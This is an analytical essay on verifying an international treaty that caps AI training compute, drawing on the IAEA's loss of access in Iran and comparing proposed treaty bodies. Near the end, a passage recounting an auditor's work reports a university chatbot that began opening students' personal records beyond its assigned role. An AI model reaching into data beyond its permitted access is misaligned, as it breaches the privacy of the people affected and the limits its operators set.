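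The scale of a violation is some evidence that the government knew about it. A government could plausibly overlook 16 chips in an office, but hardly a site with 10,000 chips and a 10-megawatt supply, especially if the treaty had required it to search for such sites. The team investigating Ltamenah reasoned in this way when it inferred high-level orders from the nature of the operation without finding the orders themselves.

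### Whether intent should matter

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon partly by its intended purpose. Chlorine is used to purify drinking water, and a cylinder of it becomes a chemical weapon only if someone intends to use it as one. Investigators in Syria therefore had to establish how each cylinder had arrived, while the presence of sarin was incriminating by itself.

Like chlorine, AI training can serve permitted or prohibited purposes. A treaty that banned only training "aimed at" superintelligence would require investigators to prove what the developers intended. Article II of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues avoids this by presuming intent when a training run exceeds a threshold. Speed limits work similarly, since the police need to measure the car's speed but don't need to establish the driver's reasons.

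The presumption would often be wrong about what developers want. Scher and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss-120B, a model OpenAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, five times the proposed limit, and it is plainly not a superintelligence. They set the limit low because nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous. A company that exceeded it would more likely want a better commercial product.

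The presumption makes more sense as a rule about who bears the risk of doubt. The accused party has the code, staff and records, so it can explain the run far more easily than inspectors can uncover a hidden purpose. Honest accidents should also be rare, because inspectors would see an approved run approaching the limit and could stop it. A developer who reached 10^24 without telling anyone would already be at 100 times the reporting threshold.

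An operator working near the limit could still exceed it by accident, for example by miscounting the work repeated after a crash or converting 8-bit operations incorrectly. The treaty could treat an overshoot of a few per cent in a declared run as a breach that the operator must correct, without accusing the state of seeking superintelligence. For larger or hidden runs, intent could still affect the response, even if a finding of violation didn't require proof of it. The draft allows military attacks as a last resort, and a presumption about a developer's motives is a weak basis for one.

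To establish a violation of the draft's ban on research, investigators would have to infer the purpose of the work from notes, messages and interviews, because the same method could improve a permitted drug model or a forbidden general one. A numerical threshold cannot settle that question, and the finding would usually be less certain than a count of chips.

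## When a state refuses access: lost knowledge and lost time

A suspected state can prevent an investigation from meeting any standard of proof by keeping inspectors out. Iran has barred them from its main nuclear plants since June 2025 and blames the two countries that bombed the plants. Its dispute with the IAEA is the best recent evidence of what a secretariat loses when access ends and how slowly governments react.

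### Iran from June 2025 to November 2026

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's Board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement because it had not cooperated over the uranium at its undeclared sites. The Board delayed reporting Iran to the Security Council to give it a last chance to cooperate. The same day, Iran announced a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026).

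Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June, before the visit could take place, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The attacks hit seven declared plants that held nuclear material. The agency stopped inspecting at once and soon withdrew all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), a report by Director General Rafael Grossi, describes the next eight months. Inspectors returned to the undamaged Bushehr power station at the end of August. On 9 September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspecting every declared site, including the bombed ones.

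By then, Britain, France and Germany had begun to bring back the UN sanctions lifted under the 2015 nuclear deal. Under the deal's "snapback" procedure, the sanctions return unless the Security Council votes to keep them lifted, so Russia and China could not veto their return. The sanctions returned on 27 September, although Russia, China and Iran say this was unlawful. When the Board demanded full information in November, Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement.

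By late February 2026, inspectors had visited every undamaged facility except a power station in the early stages of construction, but none of the bombed ones. On 28 February, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and began a longer war. The agency stopped inspecting, and until November it returned only to Bushehr.

The Board repeated its demands on 10 June by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2026). On 9 September, it voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in 20 years (ABC News, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*, 2026). The vote came fifteen months after the finding of non-compliance, a delay that the governments that proposed the resolution called "patience and prudence" (UK Government, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026).

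The UN Security Council discussed Iran's case on 27 October, but Russia and China can veto any new penalty, and Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) described the referral as largely symbolic. When the IAEA Board met again on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* (2026). By then, inspectors had not been inside the bombed plants for seventeen months.

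### Whether war excuses a refusal

Grossi maintains that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. On 2 February 2026, Iran wrote to him that normal inspections had become "legally untenable and materially impracticable". He replied the next day that Iran could not make its cooperation conditional on the removal of threats. He also repeated an offer, which Iran had not taken up, to discuss how inspectors could enter the damaged plants.

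Iran's ambassador to the agency, Najafi (2026), gave a fuller answer in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* on the day of the September vote. He argued that Iran had not suspended its obligations but could not perform them while under attack. He relied on Articles 61 and 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which allow a state to suspend a treaty if events make it impossible to perform or if circumstances have changed fundamentally. He also pointed out that the agency had withdrawn its inspectors because Iran was unsafe.

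International courts rarely accept either argument. In 1997, the International Court of Justice rejected both when Hungary used them to justify abandoning a treaty on dams across the Danube. Iran's case is also much stronger for some months than for others. Nobody could have inspected a plant safely in March 2026, but inspectors visited other Iranian sites without trouble in the eight months between the two rounds of attacks. Iran has also failed to send the written account of its nuclear material that its safeguards agreement requires, which inspectors could read without entering a ruined site. Najafi's claim that Iran suspended nothing is hard to reconcile with the law of July 2025.

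Iran has a practical reason not to report. An honest report would reveal where its enriched uranium is, and the governments that have bombed its plants want that information. In November, Iran complained to the agency about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and stressed the need for confidentiality, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is* (2026). A state under an AI treaty could also fear that what it reports will reach its adversaries. The MIRI draft would increase that fear, because it requires the secretariat to pass everything it receives to the United States and China.

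The four Western governments say that no technical or nuclear safety problem now prevents inspections. This may be true of conditions inside the plants, but it does not address Iran's fear of another attack, which one of the four governments is threatening.

### Continuity of knowledge

Seals and cameras let inspectors avoid remeasuring everything at each visit. If a container's seal is intact and the recording has no gaps, inspectors can conclude that the contents have not changed. The agency calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge".

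If there is a gap in the record, a new measurement can show how much material is present now but not what happened during the gap. Inspectors can compare the new total with the old one only if the state shows them everything, and bombing makes the comparison much harder.

The agency estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the agency's "significant quantity" of 25 kg. If inspectors eventually recovered 400 kg of the uranium, the missing 40.9 kg would contain about 24.5 kg of uranium-235, almost enough for a nuclear weapon. Iran could say that the missing uranium had leaked away during the bombing or was still under the rubble, and inspectors might be unable to disprove this.

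The knowledge gap about centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, is worse. Since February 2021, inspectors have had no access to the workshops that make them. Even if inspectors counted every centrifuge Iran showed them, they would not know how many others it had built. The Congressional Research Service quotes a June 2026 report in which Grossi wrote that this knowledge "cannot be restored".

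Iran and the agency had tried to prevent that loss. In 2021 they agreed that the agency's cameras would keep running and that the recordings would stay in storage until Iran returned to the 2015 deal. Inspectors could then have watched what they had missed. But what Iran called a terrorist attack damaged cameras at one workshop that June, and Iran kept inspectors out of the workshop for months. In June 2022, after the Board criticised Iran, the agency complied with Iran's request to remove all the cameras and other equipment installed under the deal. Stored recordings can preserve evidence during a political dispute, but only if the equipment survives and the state leaves it in place.

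Computing resembles the centrifuge problem more than the uranium one. If a data centre with 10,000 H100s cut off its monitors for a week, returning inspectors could check every serial number and find no chip missing, but they could not tell whether the chips had spent the week answering customers' questions or had completed two training runs above the MIRI draft's limit.

### What the agency can still learn from outside

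Satellite images of Isfahan show regular traffic at the entrance to the tunnels where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The IAEA told Iran about this in February 2026 and asked to inspect the tunnels. Its analysts also saw activity at the damaged enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow but could not tell what it was for. A truck at a tunnel entrance could be removing uranium, clearing rubble or delivering cement.

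Governments can add their own intelligence. The American Director of National Intelligence testified in March 2026 that Iran had not resumed enrichment. Iran agreed, and its foreign minister said that the uranium was "under the rubble" with no plan to recover it. The two sides had opposite interests, so their agreement is some evidence, but inspectors cannot confirm either statement. In November they still did not know the exact location of the new plant at Isfahan, which they had planned to visit in June 2025.

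The agency therefore has only an old inventory and pictures of buildings, although its own guidelines call for checking highly enriched uranium every month. An AI secretariat that could monitor only a site's heat and power use would know little about the purpose of the work there, just as the agency knows little about the trucks.

### What a refusal proves

The Board found that Iran had failed to cooperate, and separately that the agency was "not able to verify" that no material had gone to weapons. A refusal of access can establish both findings without proof of what the state is hiding. Najafi objected that the agency had never found even one gram of diverted material, and that the Board needs credible evidence of a breach before it finds a state in non-compliance. He is right that nobody has proved diversion, but the Board did not claim otherwise.

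A harder question is whether a refusal is also evidence of diversion. In 1949, the International Court of Justice considered mines that had damaged British warships in Albanian waters. Because Albania controlled the territory, the judges let Britain rely more freely on indirect evidence, and they inferred from it that Albania must have known about the mines. But they did not treat Albania's control of its waters alone as proof. They also drew no conclusion against Britain when it withheld its own naval orders as secret.

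As with a veto in the Executive Council, how strongly a refusal suggests a violation depends on how often innocent states refuse. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance a state is violating a treaty, and that violators refuse inspections 95% of the time. If only 10% of innocent states refuse, a refusal raises the chance of a violation to 51%. But if the state has just been bombed, and 80% of innocent states would refuse in its position, the chance rises only to 12%. For the same reason, the attacks on Iran made its refusal less informative.

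Iran's behaviour before June 2025 is therefore better evidence than its behaviour since. For years before its plants were bombed, Iran gave inspectors no credible explanation for the uranium at its undeclared sites and, according to Grossi, cleaned up places they wanted to examine.

### What military strikes do to later inspections

The attacks of June 2025 reduced Iran's ability to make bomb material. Murphy reports that they destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. But inspectors had been visiting those plants regularly. They were among the most closely watched sites in the country, and because of the attacks the agency now knows almost nothing about them.

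A bombed state also has less reason to declare its sites. Iran told the agency about the Isfahan plant one day before the first attack and has still not given the plant's exact location. Other governments may conclude that an accurate declaration gives their enemies a list of targets. Iraq greatly expanded its secret nuclear weapons work after Israel bombed its declared reactor in 1981, although historians disagree about how much the attack caused this.

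Strikes on a data centre, which the MIRI draft allows as a last resort, would create similar problems. Suppose an attack destroyed a site with 10,000 H100s, and investigators could identify all but 200 (2%) of the chips in the wreckage. If the owner had removed those 200 beforehand, the owner could use them to complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about five months at 40% of their peak speed. The attack might also destroy the logs that could have shown whether the original run was forbidden, while a copy of the trained model could survive on a memory stick.

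Strikes might still be justified if a dangerous run was under way and nothing else could stop it. But governments would then be much less certain about what the state had left, and that uncertainty could become an argument for attacking again.

### Treaty deadlines and the speed of training

The agency bases its inspection intervals on how long a state would need to turn nuclear material into a bomb. The interval is one month for highly enriched uranium, which needs little further work, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

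The same principle gives very different intervals for chips. At 40% of peak speed, 1,000 H100-equivalents need 29 days to perform 10^24 operations, so monthly inspections would roughly suit a site of that size. A site with 10,000 would need a visit every three days. For 100,000, the calculation is:

10^24 ÷ (100,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4) ≈ 25,000 seconds, or 7 hours

No inspection team could return every seven hours, so large sites would need continuous monitoring. If a state cut off that monitoring, the MIRI draft would give it five days to answer questions, and another 24 hours to open the site once the Executive Council ordered an inspection. The table shows how many complete 10^24 FLOP runs would fit into this delay and several others.

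| Delay | Length | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, access only | 24 hours | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Chemical challenge inspection, at its slowest | 5 days | 0 | 1 | 17 |
| MIRI draft, questions and then access | 6 days | 0 | 2 | 20 |
| Appointing arbitrators in a nuclear dispute | 60 days | 2 | 20 | 205 |
| Iran's bombed plants, to 19 November 2026 | 17 months | 17 | 179 | 1,792 |

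The MIRI figures don't include time for the Council's deliberations. Each day of debate would allow three more runs at the largest site. The operator could instead use the six days for one long run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the estimated size of DeepSeek-R1's training run.

How much this matters depends on what scale of training is dangerous, which Scher and colleagues say nobody knows. If the danger began only at 10^27 FLOP, the same 100,000 chips would need more than nine months, and a six-day delay would take up just 2% of that time. A slow procedure can therefore enforce a high limit much better than a low one.

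Faster deadlines can also stop a run only if someone suspects a violation before it ends. After that, they matter only for preserving evidence.

### Ways to reduce the cost of delay

Under each of these procedures, a state can gain time by stalling and lose little. Negotiators could change this in several ways, but each would be expensive or open to abuse.

The treaty body could station inspectors permanently at large data centres, as the United States once did at the Votkinsk missile factory. Staffing one post day and night takes about five people, so covering the estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW would take between 1,700 and 6,600 inspectors. The OPCW has about 100. A state could still expel the inspectors, as North Korea did in 2002 and 2009, but an expulsion is obvious at once, so other governments would not have to spend five days asking for an explanation. Resident inspectors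 would not help at undeclared sites, and a secretariat would probably withdraw them in a war, as the IAEA did from Iran.

Manufacturers could build chips that run only with a digital licence, which the treaty body would renew while monitoring continued. If a state refused access, the chips would stop when their licences expired, without any vote. The licences would have to expire in less than seven hours to prevent a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents from completing a run of 10^24 FLOP after a refusal. With weekly licences, the site could complete 23 such runs before the chips stopped.

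If chips needed short licences to keep running, a failure at the licensing office could shut down hospitals and banks within hours. Whoever controlled the licences could also threaten to shut down another country's computing in a crisis. China and the United States would probably not accept each other's control, and if both had to approve every renewal, either could shut down the other's chips by refusing. Existing chips have no such licensing lock, and a government with time and good engineers might remove it from new ones.

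**A presumption of violation.** Under the treaty, a party that misses the deadline for access could be presumed to have broken the limit unless it proves otherwise. Penalties agreed in advance would then follow unless the Council voted to stop them. The snapback of sanctions on Iran worked this way, and no veto could prevent it. It also showed the limits of an automatic rule, since Russia and China denied that the sanctions were valid.

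The presumption would be unfair to a state that had a good reason to refuse. A rival could attack a site, or threaten to, and then benefit when the owner kept inspectors out. The treaty would need an exception for sites under attack, perhaps only if the owner supplied electricity readings or left sealed cameras running. The automatic penalties should also be mild and reversible, such as a ban on buying chips. The presumption would be a weak basis for a military attack, as is the MIRI draft's presumption of intent.

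The treaty could require the owner to switch off the chips as soon as another party requested an inspection, and to keep them off until inspectors arrived or the Council dismissed the request. This would prevent all 20 runs in the six-day example. It would also reveal no secrets, because nothing would be running on the chips. Outsiders could check compliance at a large site without entering it. A hundred thousand H100s draw about 130 megawatts, so satellites with infrared sensors should be able to detect whether the cooling plant has gone cold.

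The cost to an innocent owner is modest by industry standards. If the chips rent for $2 an hour each, six idle days cost about $29 million, or 1% of the roughly $3 billion they cost to buy at 2025 prices. The treaty body could compensate the owner when inspectors found nothing, and charge a party that repeatedly made baseless requests. Without such a charge, a government could use inspection requests to shut down a competitor's data centres.

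A freeze seems the best of these remedies for large sites, because it removes the benefit of stalling and needs no new technology. It would work less well at small sites, whose power use is hard to see from outside, and it would not stop staff from wiping disks before switching off the machines. Owners would also ask to keep essential services running, and exempting 5% of the chips at the largest site would leave 5,000 in use, enough to complete a forbidden run in about six days.

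## Designs for an AI treaty body compared

An AI treaty would have to give someone the power to register chips, enter buildings and judge the evidence, and published proposals differ on who that should be. Some would create a central agency with its own inspectors, while the MIRI draft leaves most of the checking to the United States and China. Others would rely first on automatic monitoring, or on countries with no advanced AI industry to protect.

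### A central agency

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains an early treaty text that bans AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, the limit MIRI later chose for training. The ban covers possession and use as well as development, so governments would have to switch off models that the MIRI draft would let them keep.

Miotti's treaty creates no inspectors. Each state reports the size and location of its own large concentrations of chips. It also promises to negotiate in good faith about an international agency and about letting independent evaluators investigate inside its borders. States report suspected violations to the UN Security Council, where a permanent member could use its veto to protect itself or an ally.

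The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also began with a ban and no inspectorate. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its germ-weapons programme after joining, and talks on an inspection protocol collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the text. States that have already secured a ban may see little reason to accept inspectors.

Miotti's text also defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation. Developers do most of their training in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, so on a literal reading little of it would count towards the limit. MIRI's counting rule avoids this problem.

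*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (If Anyone Builds It, September 2025) specifies most of what Miotti left open. It establishes an International Superintelligence Agency, whose secretariat employs the inspectors. All parties belong to a Conference, which meets at least once a year and adopts the budget. An Executive Council of 15 members, none with a veto, approves challenge inspections by majority vote. It consists of the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten members elected by the Conference for two-year terms.

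Eight votes would therefore always be enough to order an inspection of an American or Chinese site. Six might be enough, because a quorum is ten members and the text doesn't specify whether the required majority is of the whole Council or of the members present.

The agency would review the code and data behind declared training runs. It would share information about a run with other governments only if it found a violation, and would then give all of them enough to judge the case. This protects a company in France much better than the November rule that everything goes to Washington and Beijing. However, an agency that held training code from every country would be an obvious target for spies.

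Developers would also deal with one authority instead of two. A developer could start training a medium-sized model if the agency did not answer its request within 30 days. The agency could extend this deadline any number of times, though a party could appeal against excessive delay.

Members would pay on a scale derived from the UN's budget scale, with minimum and maximum shares set by the Council. On the UN's current scale, the United States pays 22% and China about 20%. Together they would supply around two-fifths of the money and hold two of the 15 seats. The United States has often paid its UN dues late or only in part, and it could do the same if the agency voted to inspect it.

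### Why MIRI moved to two powers

The MIRI draft, published two months later, dropped the central agency. Its technical body coordinates and sets common rules, but the United States and China do much of the verification themselves, partly through their existing intelligence services.

Scher and colleagues give three main reasons. The first is that no AI agreement can work without the United States and China, so they think its decision-making should reflect the two countries' power. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last perhaps six months before a Chinese company caught up. A joint pause that nobody enforced elsewhere might last a couple of years before developers in a third country caught up. They expect the two powers to bring in nearly everyone else through persuasion, access to AI infrastructure and, where necessary, sanctions.

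The rules can also follow the technology faster when fewer governments must agree to a change. The November text has this advantage only while Washington and Beijing agree, and a disagreement between them could last indefinitely. Under the September text, the Council seeks consensus on a rule change for 24 hours and then votes.

The third reason, lack of trust, is the most persuasive. Scher and colleagues expect each power to assume the other is hiding chips, and think each must be able to check to its own satisfaction. An American president would be unlikely to stake national security on the word of an agency in Geneva. This is a reason for the two powers to inspect each other, but not for them to run inspections in Brazil or India. If they accused a third country of cheating, that country would have no neutral institution to turn to, and other governments would have only the accusers' word.

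Nuclear arms control has used both mutual inspection and an international agency at the same time. IAEA inspectors check states without nuclear weapons, while American and Russian inspectors checked each other under New START. An AI treaty could combine mutual inspection between the United States and China with an agency for all other states. This combination would fit the historical data of Andersson Sundén and colleagues, in which pairs of states nearly always inspect each other and larger groups often use an institution. It would also repeat the inequality that many states resent in the nuclear system.

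### Monitoring first, inspections second

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose one new organisation for all parties. They reject both relying on bilateral exchanges and giving the IAEA the extra work. An "IAEA for AI" normally means a new body modelled on the agency. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) pairs such a body with a non-proliferation treaty and a partnership of American allies.

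The Uppsala design has three layers:

1. A global network monitors computing activity continuously.
2. Inspectors visit sites where the network finds an anomaly or where a party asks for a visit. They also routinely visit the most important facilities.
3. Certain anomalies trigger a challenge inspection automatically.

The organisation would resemble the OPCW, especially in how it works with industry, while the network would be modelled on the test-ban organisation. Using sensors before inspectors should save money, because sensors can watch many sites at once and inspectors are scarce. The main weakness is that the network would depend on records from power companies, customs offices and cloud providers, whereas the test-ban organisation's stations can record an explosion even in a country that refuses to cooperate. A government hiding a project could supply false records, and the project's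 operators would be unlikely to reveal it.

The two models also differ on who sees the data. The test-ban organisation sends its measurements to all members, which is fairly harmless for data on tremors and air samples. Records of cloud use, however, could reveal which companies are growing and where an army does its computing. Many states would refuse to contribute these records if the new body shared them with every member, but members would have to trust the body's analysis if it kept the records to itself. Andersson Sundén and colleagues call for multilateral information sharing but do not say who may see what. They also do not say who would decide whether a party had broken the treaty, and the two models differ on this too.

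Another option avoids building a large new inspectorate. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty under which an international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee audits of companies' models, information security and governance. The network could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. Several of these institutes already employ people who understand the technology. But if each institute audited the companies in its own country, the American institute would have to halt an American company while the Chinese institute was still deciding whether to halt a Chinese one.

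### Verifiers from countries without frontier labs

The Lowy Institute's case for Australia starts from this conflict of interest. A country with leading AI companies might go easy on them or use an inspection to learn a rival's methods. Australia has no such companies to favour and no advanced programme that could use stolen secrets.

Australia also has experience with arms-control treaties. It hosts 21 of the test-ban network's facilities, the third most of any country, and has an office that handles its nuclear and chemical treaty obligations. In 1996, when one state was blocking the test-ban treaty in talks that required consensus, Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it. The Lowy Institute wants the government to fund research on AI verification, including tests in working data centres. Australia has about 160 data centres and 90 more in development.

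The test-ban case is also a warning, because middle powers rescued the text but could not make the holdouts ratify it. Australia is an American ally with close intelligence ties to Washington, and the Lowy Institute concedes that Beijing and Washington would be unlikely to trust it equally.

One design lets each side choose some of the verifiers. The Korean armistice of 1953 did this for inspections of arms deliveries. One side nominated Sweden and Switzerland to the inspection commission, and the other nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. Because each side had chosen two members, it often deadlocked, and the American-led UN Command ended the commission's inspections in the South in 1956. An AI treaty body of this kind would need a fifth member that both sides accept, or a rule that any two members can start an inspection.

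The Lowy proposal concerns who does the checking, so it could be combined with any of the four designs in the table.

| Design | Who approves suspicion-based inspections | Who sees raw data | Who pays | Who can block a finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti's treaty, 2023 | Left to later talks | Left to later talks | Left to later talks | Any permanent member, if the Security Council decides |
| Central agency, September 2025 | A majority of the 15-member Council | The agency | All parties, on a scale derived from the UN's | No single state |
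| MIRI draft, November 2025 | Every member of the Council | The technical body, the United States and China | The Council sets the budget | Any Council member |
| Uppsala organisation, 2026 | Nobody, if an automatic trigger applies | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |

The central agency has the strongest formal powers, so the countries that matter most are the least likely to accept it. They would give up much less under the MIRI draft.

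### Legal proposals from 2026

Several lawyers argued in 2026 that the United States and China have good reasons to accept limits even though they distrust each other. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) treats the warnings from company heads as grounds for urgent international legal work. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026), published in Fortune, calls for a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes.

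In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026), the law professors Craig Martin and Michael Kelly argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they argue that governments can constrain both the development and the deployment of advanced AI in ways that others can verify and independently audit. Constraining deployment goes further than MIRI's proposal, which leaves existing models in use.

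Whether restraint is rational depends on what a country could win by racing alone. Suppose, for illustration, that each country values mutual restraint at 10 and a race between the two at 4. Holding back while the other races is worth 0, and racing while the other holds back is worth 8. If p is the chance that the other country holds back, restraint is the better choice when

10p > 8p + 4(1 − p)

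When p is above two-thirds, each country would prefer restraint if it were fairly confident that the other would also show restraint. A treaty body could give them that confidence.

Now suppose that a country which raced alone would gain a lasting monopoly worth 12. Racing then pays better whatever the other country does, and reassurance alone cannot help. A body that caught cheats early still could. If it exposes a secret project in time with probability d, and both countries then race, cheating on a country that complies is worth

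12(1 − d) + 4d = 12 − 8d

This falls below 10 once d exceeds 25%. If a monopoly were worth 20, the body would need to catch more than 62.5% of secret projects. The case for mutual restraint therefore depends on how decisive governments think a lead in AI would be and how good the inspectors are.

Researchers from both countries have begun to work on the second question together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that the other side can check. A statement that no training run exceeded 10^24 FLOP is concrete enough, for example, whereas a promise not to seek superintelligence is too broad. The paper discusses verification based on oversight, proof and infrastructure as complementary approaches, and calls for research on methods that both countries could trust. IFP, an American think tank, recommends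 that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. Both the research and the preparation can proceed before the two governments agree on a cap.

### Pay, turnover and outdated rules

Any of these bodies would have to hire people who can recognise a disguised training run. Staffing every data centre above 10 MW day and night would take 1,700 to 6,600 people. At $105,000 each, the middle of the current pay range for international inspectors, they would cost $180 million to $690 million a year. At $500,000 each, the least that Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect a senior engineer at a leading AI company to earn, they would cost $850 million to $3.3 billion a year.

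Few inspectors would need an engineer's training, however. Someone who checks serial numbers and seals does not need to know how to build a model. Suppose an agency has 300 inspectors, of whom 40 are specialists earning $1 million a year and the rest earn $105,000. Their salaries would total about $67 million a year, less than a quarter of what 10,000 H100s cost. Governments could easily afford this, but the specialists' salaries might be hard to arrange inside the UN system, which sets professional pay by comparison with the American federal civil service. The treaty would probably need its own pay scale.

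A moratorium on training large models would also mean that companies need far fewer people who know how to train them, and some of those people might welcome a job as an inspector. The pay gap would be widest before the treaty took effect, when governments have to design the procedures, and under any agreement that let development continue.

Companies could lend engineers in the meantime, but they would return to their employers knowing how rivals work. UNSCOM's experience in Iraq is a reason to avoid borrowed staff. An agency could instead bar departing inspectors from the industry for a year or two, but this would make the job less attractive, so the agency would have to pay more.

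The OPCW's seven-year limit on service means that a team of 100 loses about 14 people and their expertise each year. Permanent posts have a drawback too, because an inspector who left the industry seven years ago may not recognise current methods. Longer contracts with regular retraining would suit the work better than either.

The rules would go out of date as quickly as the staff's knowledge. Miotti's treaty guarantees only one review of its thresholds a year, and at the recent pace of algorithmic progress a limit could be three times too loose by the next review. Both the September and the November texts let the head of the secretariat change thresholds for thirty days in an emergency. Keeping the change after that requires a majority of the Council under the September text, but the November text requires consensus, so either power could let the change lapse.

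The annexes, which would contain most inspection procedures, are slower to change in the September text. The Council recommends revisions and the Conference adopts them, so unless members called a special session, a new procedure could be delayed by up to a year. It would be quicker to let the secretariat update technical manuals itself and to reserve votes for changes to what inspectors may see or where they may go.

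### Objections to an AI inspectorate

Some critics reject the idea of an AI treaty altogether. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, start from the premise that governments are investing so heavily in AI because of the power it could give a state. In the terms of the example above, they are describing a large prize for the winner, and a larger prize requires better inspectors. They also cite a broad Pentagon definition of AI, which covers any machine that performs tasks normally requiring human intelligence, such as recognising patterns or making predictions.

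No inspectorate could police everything in that definition. The treaty drafts avoid the problem by limiting chips and computation, which inspectors can count. But in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher of MIRI acknowledges that it is hard to tell harmless AI activity from dangerous activity. The objection is therefore much stronger against bans on research than against limits on large data centres.

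Other sceptics doubt that national regulators would enforce the rules. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how an AI treaty might fail in China, warns that Chinese regulators can lack the independence and power to enforce even national law. As a partial answer, it notes that IAEA inspectors work alongside Chinese nuclear agencies that also answer to the Communist Party. That is a useful precedent for technical cooperation, but a poor one for an AI cap. As a recognised nuclear-weapon state, China chooses which civilian plants to offer for inspection, and the inspectors are not there to stop it from making bombs.

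Another fear is that the inspectorate would become a tool of surveillance. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the powers to control AI hardware centrally, monitor training runs and track researchers. They reply that the present course is worse, because a superintelligence that obeyed its owners could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. They add that the American government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear plants and restricts publication of nuclear research. To limit the new powers, they suggest narrow mandates, transparency and multilateral control.

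The comparison with superintelligence will persuade only readers who think someone might soon build it. The existing American powers show that such measures are feasible, but won't reassure anyone who already objects to them. Multilateral control is the best of the proposed safeguards, and the November draft has less of it than the September draft, under which a Conference of all parties would have adopted the budget and elected most of the Council. Under the two-power model, Washington and Beijing could agree to misuse the system, and the other members could not outvote them.

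Some people would accept monitoring without a cap, as in Daley's imagined agreement between two governments to have large training runs declared. National law would require laboratories and cloud companies to keep records that nobody can secretly alter. A jointly governed secretariat would receive a narrow set of these records, compare them with chip inventories, and ask for managed access if it found a discrepancy. The two governments would agree in advance on what counted as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

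Such a bargain requires less, but Daley thinks it is plausible only if neither side expects a small lead to become permanent. A country that hoped for a lasting monopoly would gain nothing by warning its rival. The bargain also would not satisfy anyone who thinks superintelligence would be fatal whoever builds it, because a declared run could still go ahead. But Scher and colleagues propose to reach their own agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures, so supporters and opponents of a cap could start with much the same institution.

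In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, August (2026), who audits AI systems professionally, expects no pause because no company or country can risk stopping first. August instead proposes three national requirements: registration of advanced models before release, incident reports within a fixed legal deadline, and independent audits that include systems still in testing. In one of August's audits, a university chatbot meant to answer general questions had begun opening students' personal records. The engineers found this in the access logs and fixed it, but no rule required them to record the incident. August reports that most organisations keep no records of such incidents. An international inspector who asked for several years of these records would often find none, even where nobody had tried to hide anything.

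*Treaty-Following AI* notes that states may dislike having their compliance monitored. It proposes reducing the need for inspectors by using AI agents that follow instructions unless doing so would breach a designated treaty. A government could show good faith by using only such agents. Its rivals would still need access to its computers to check that it had installed the agents everywhere and had not retrained them.
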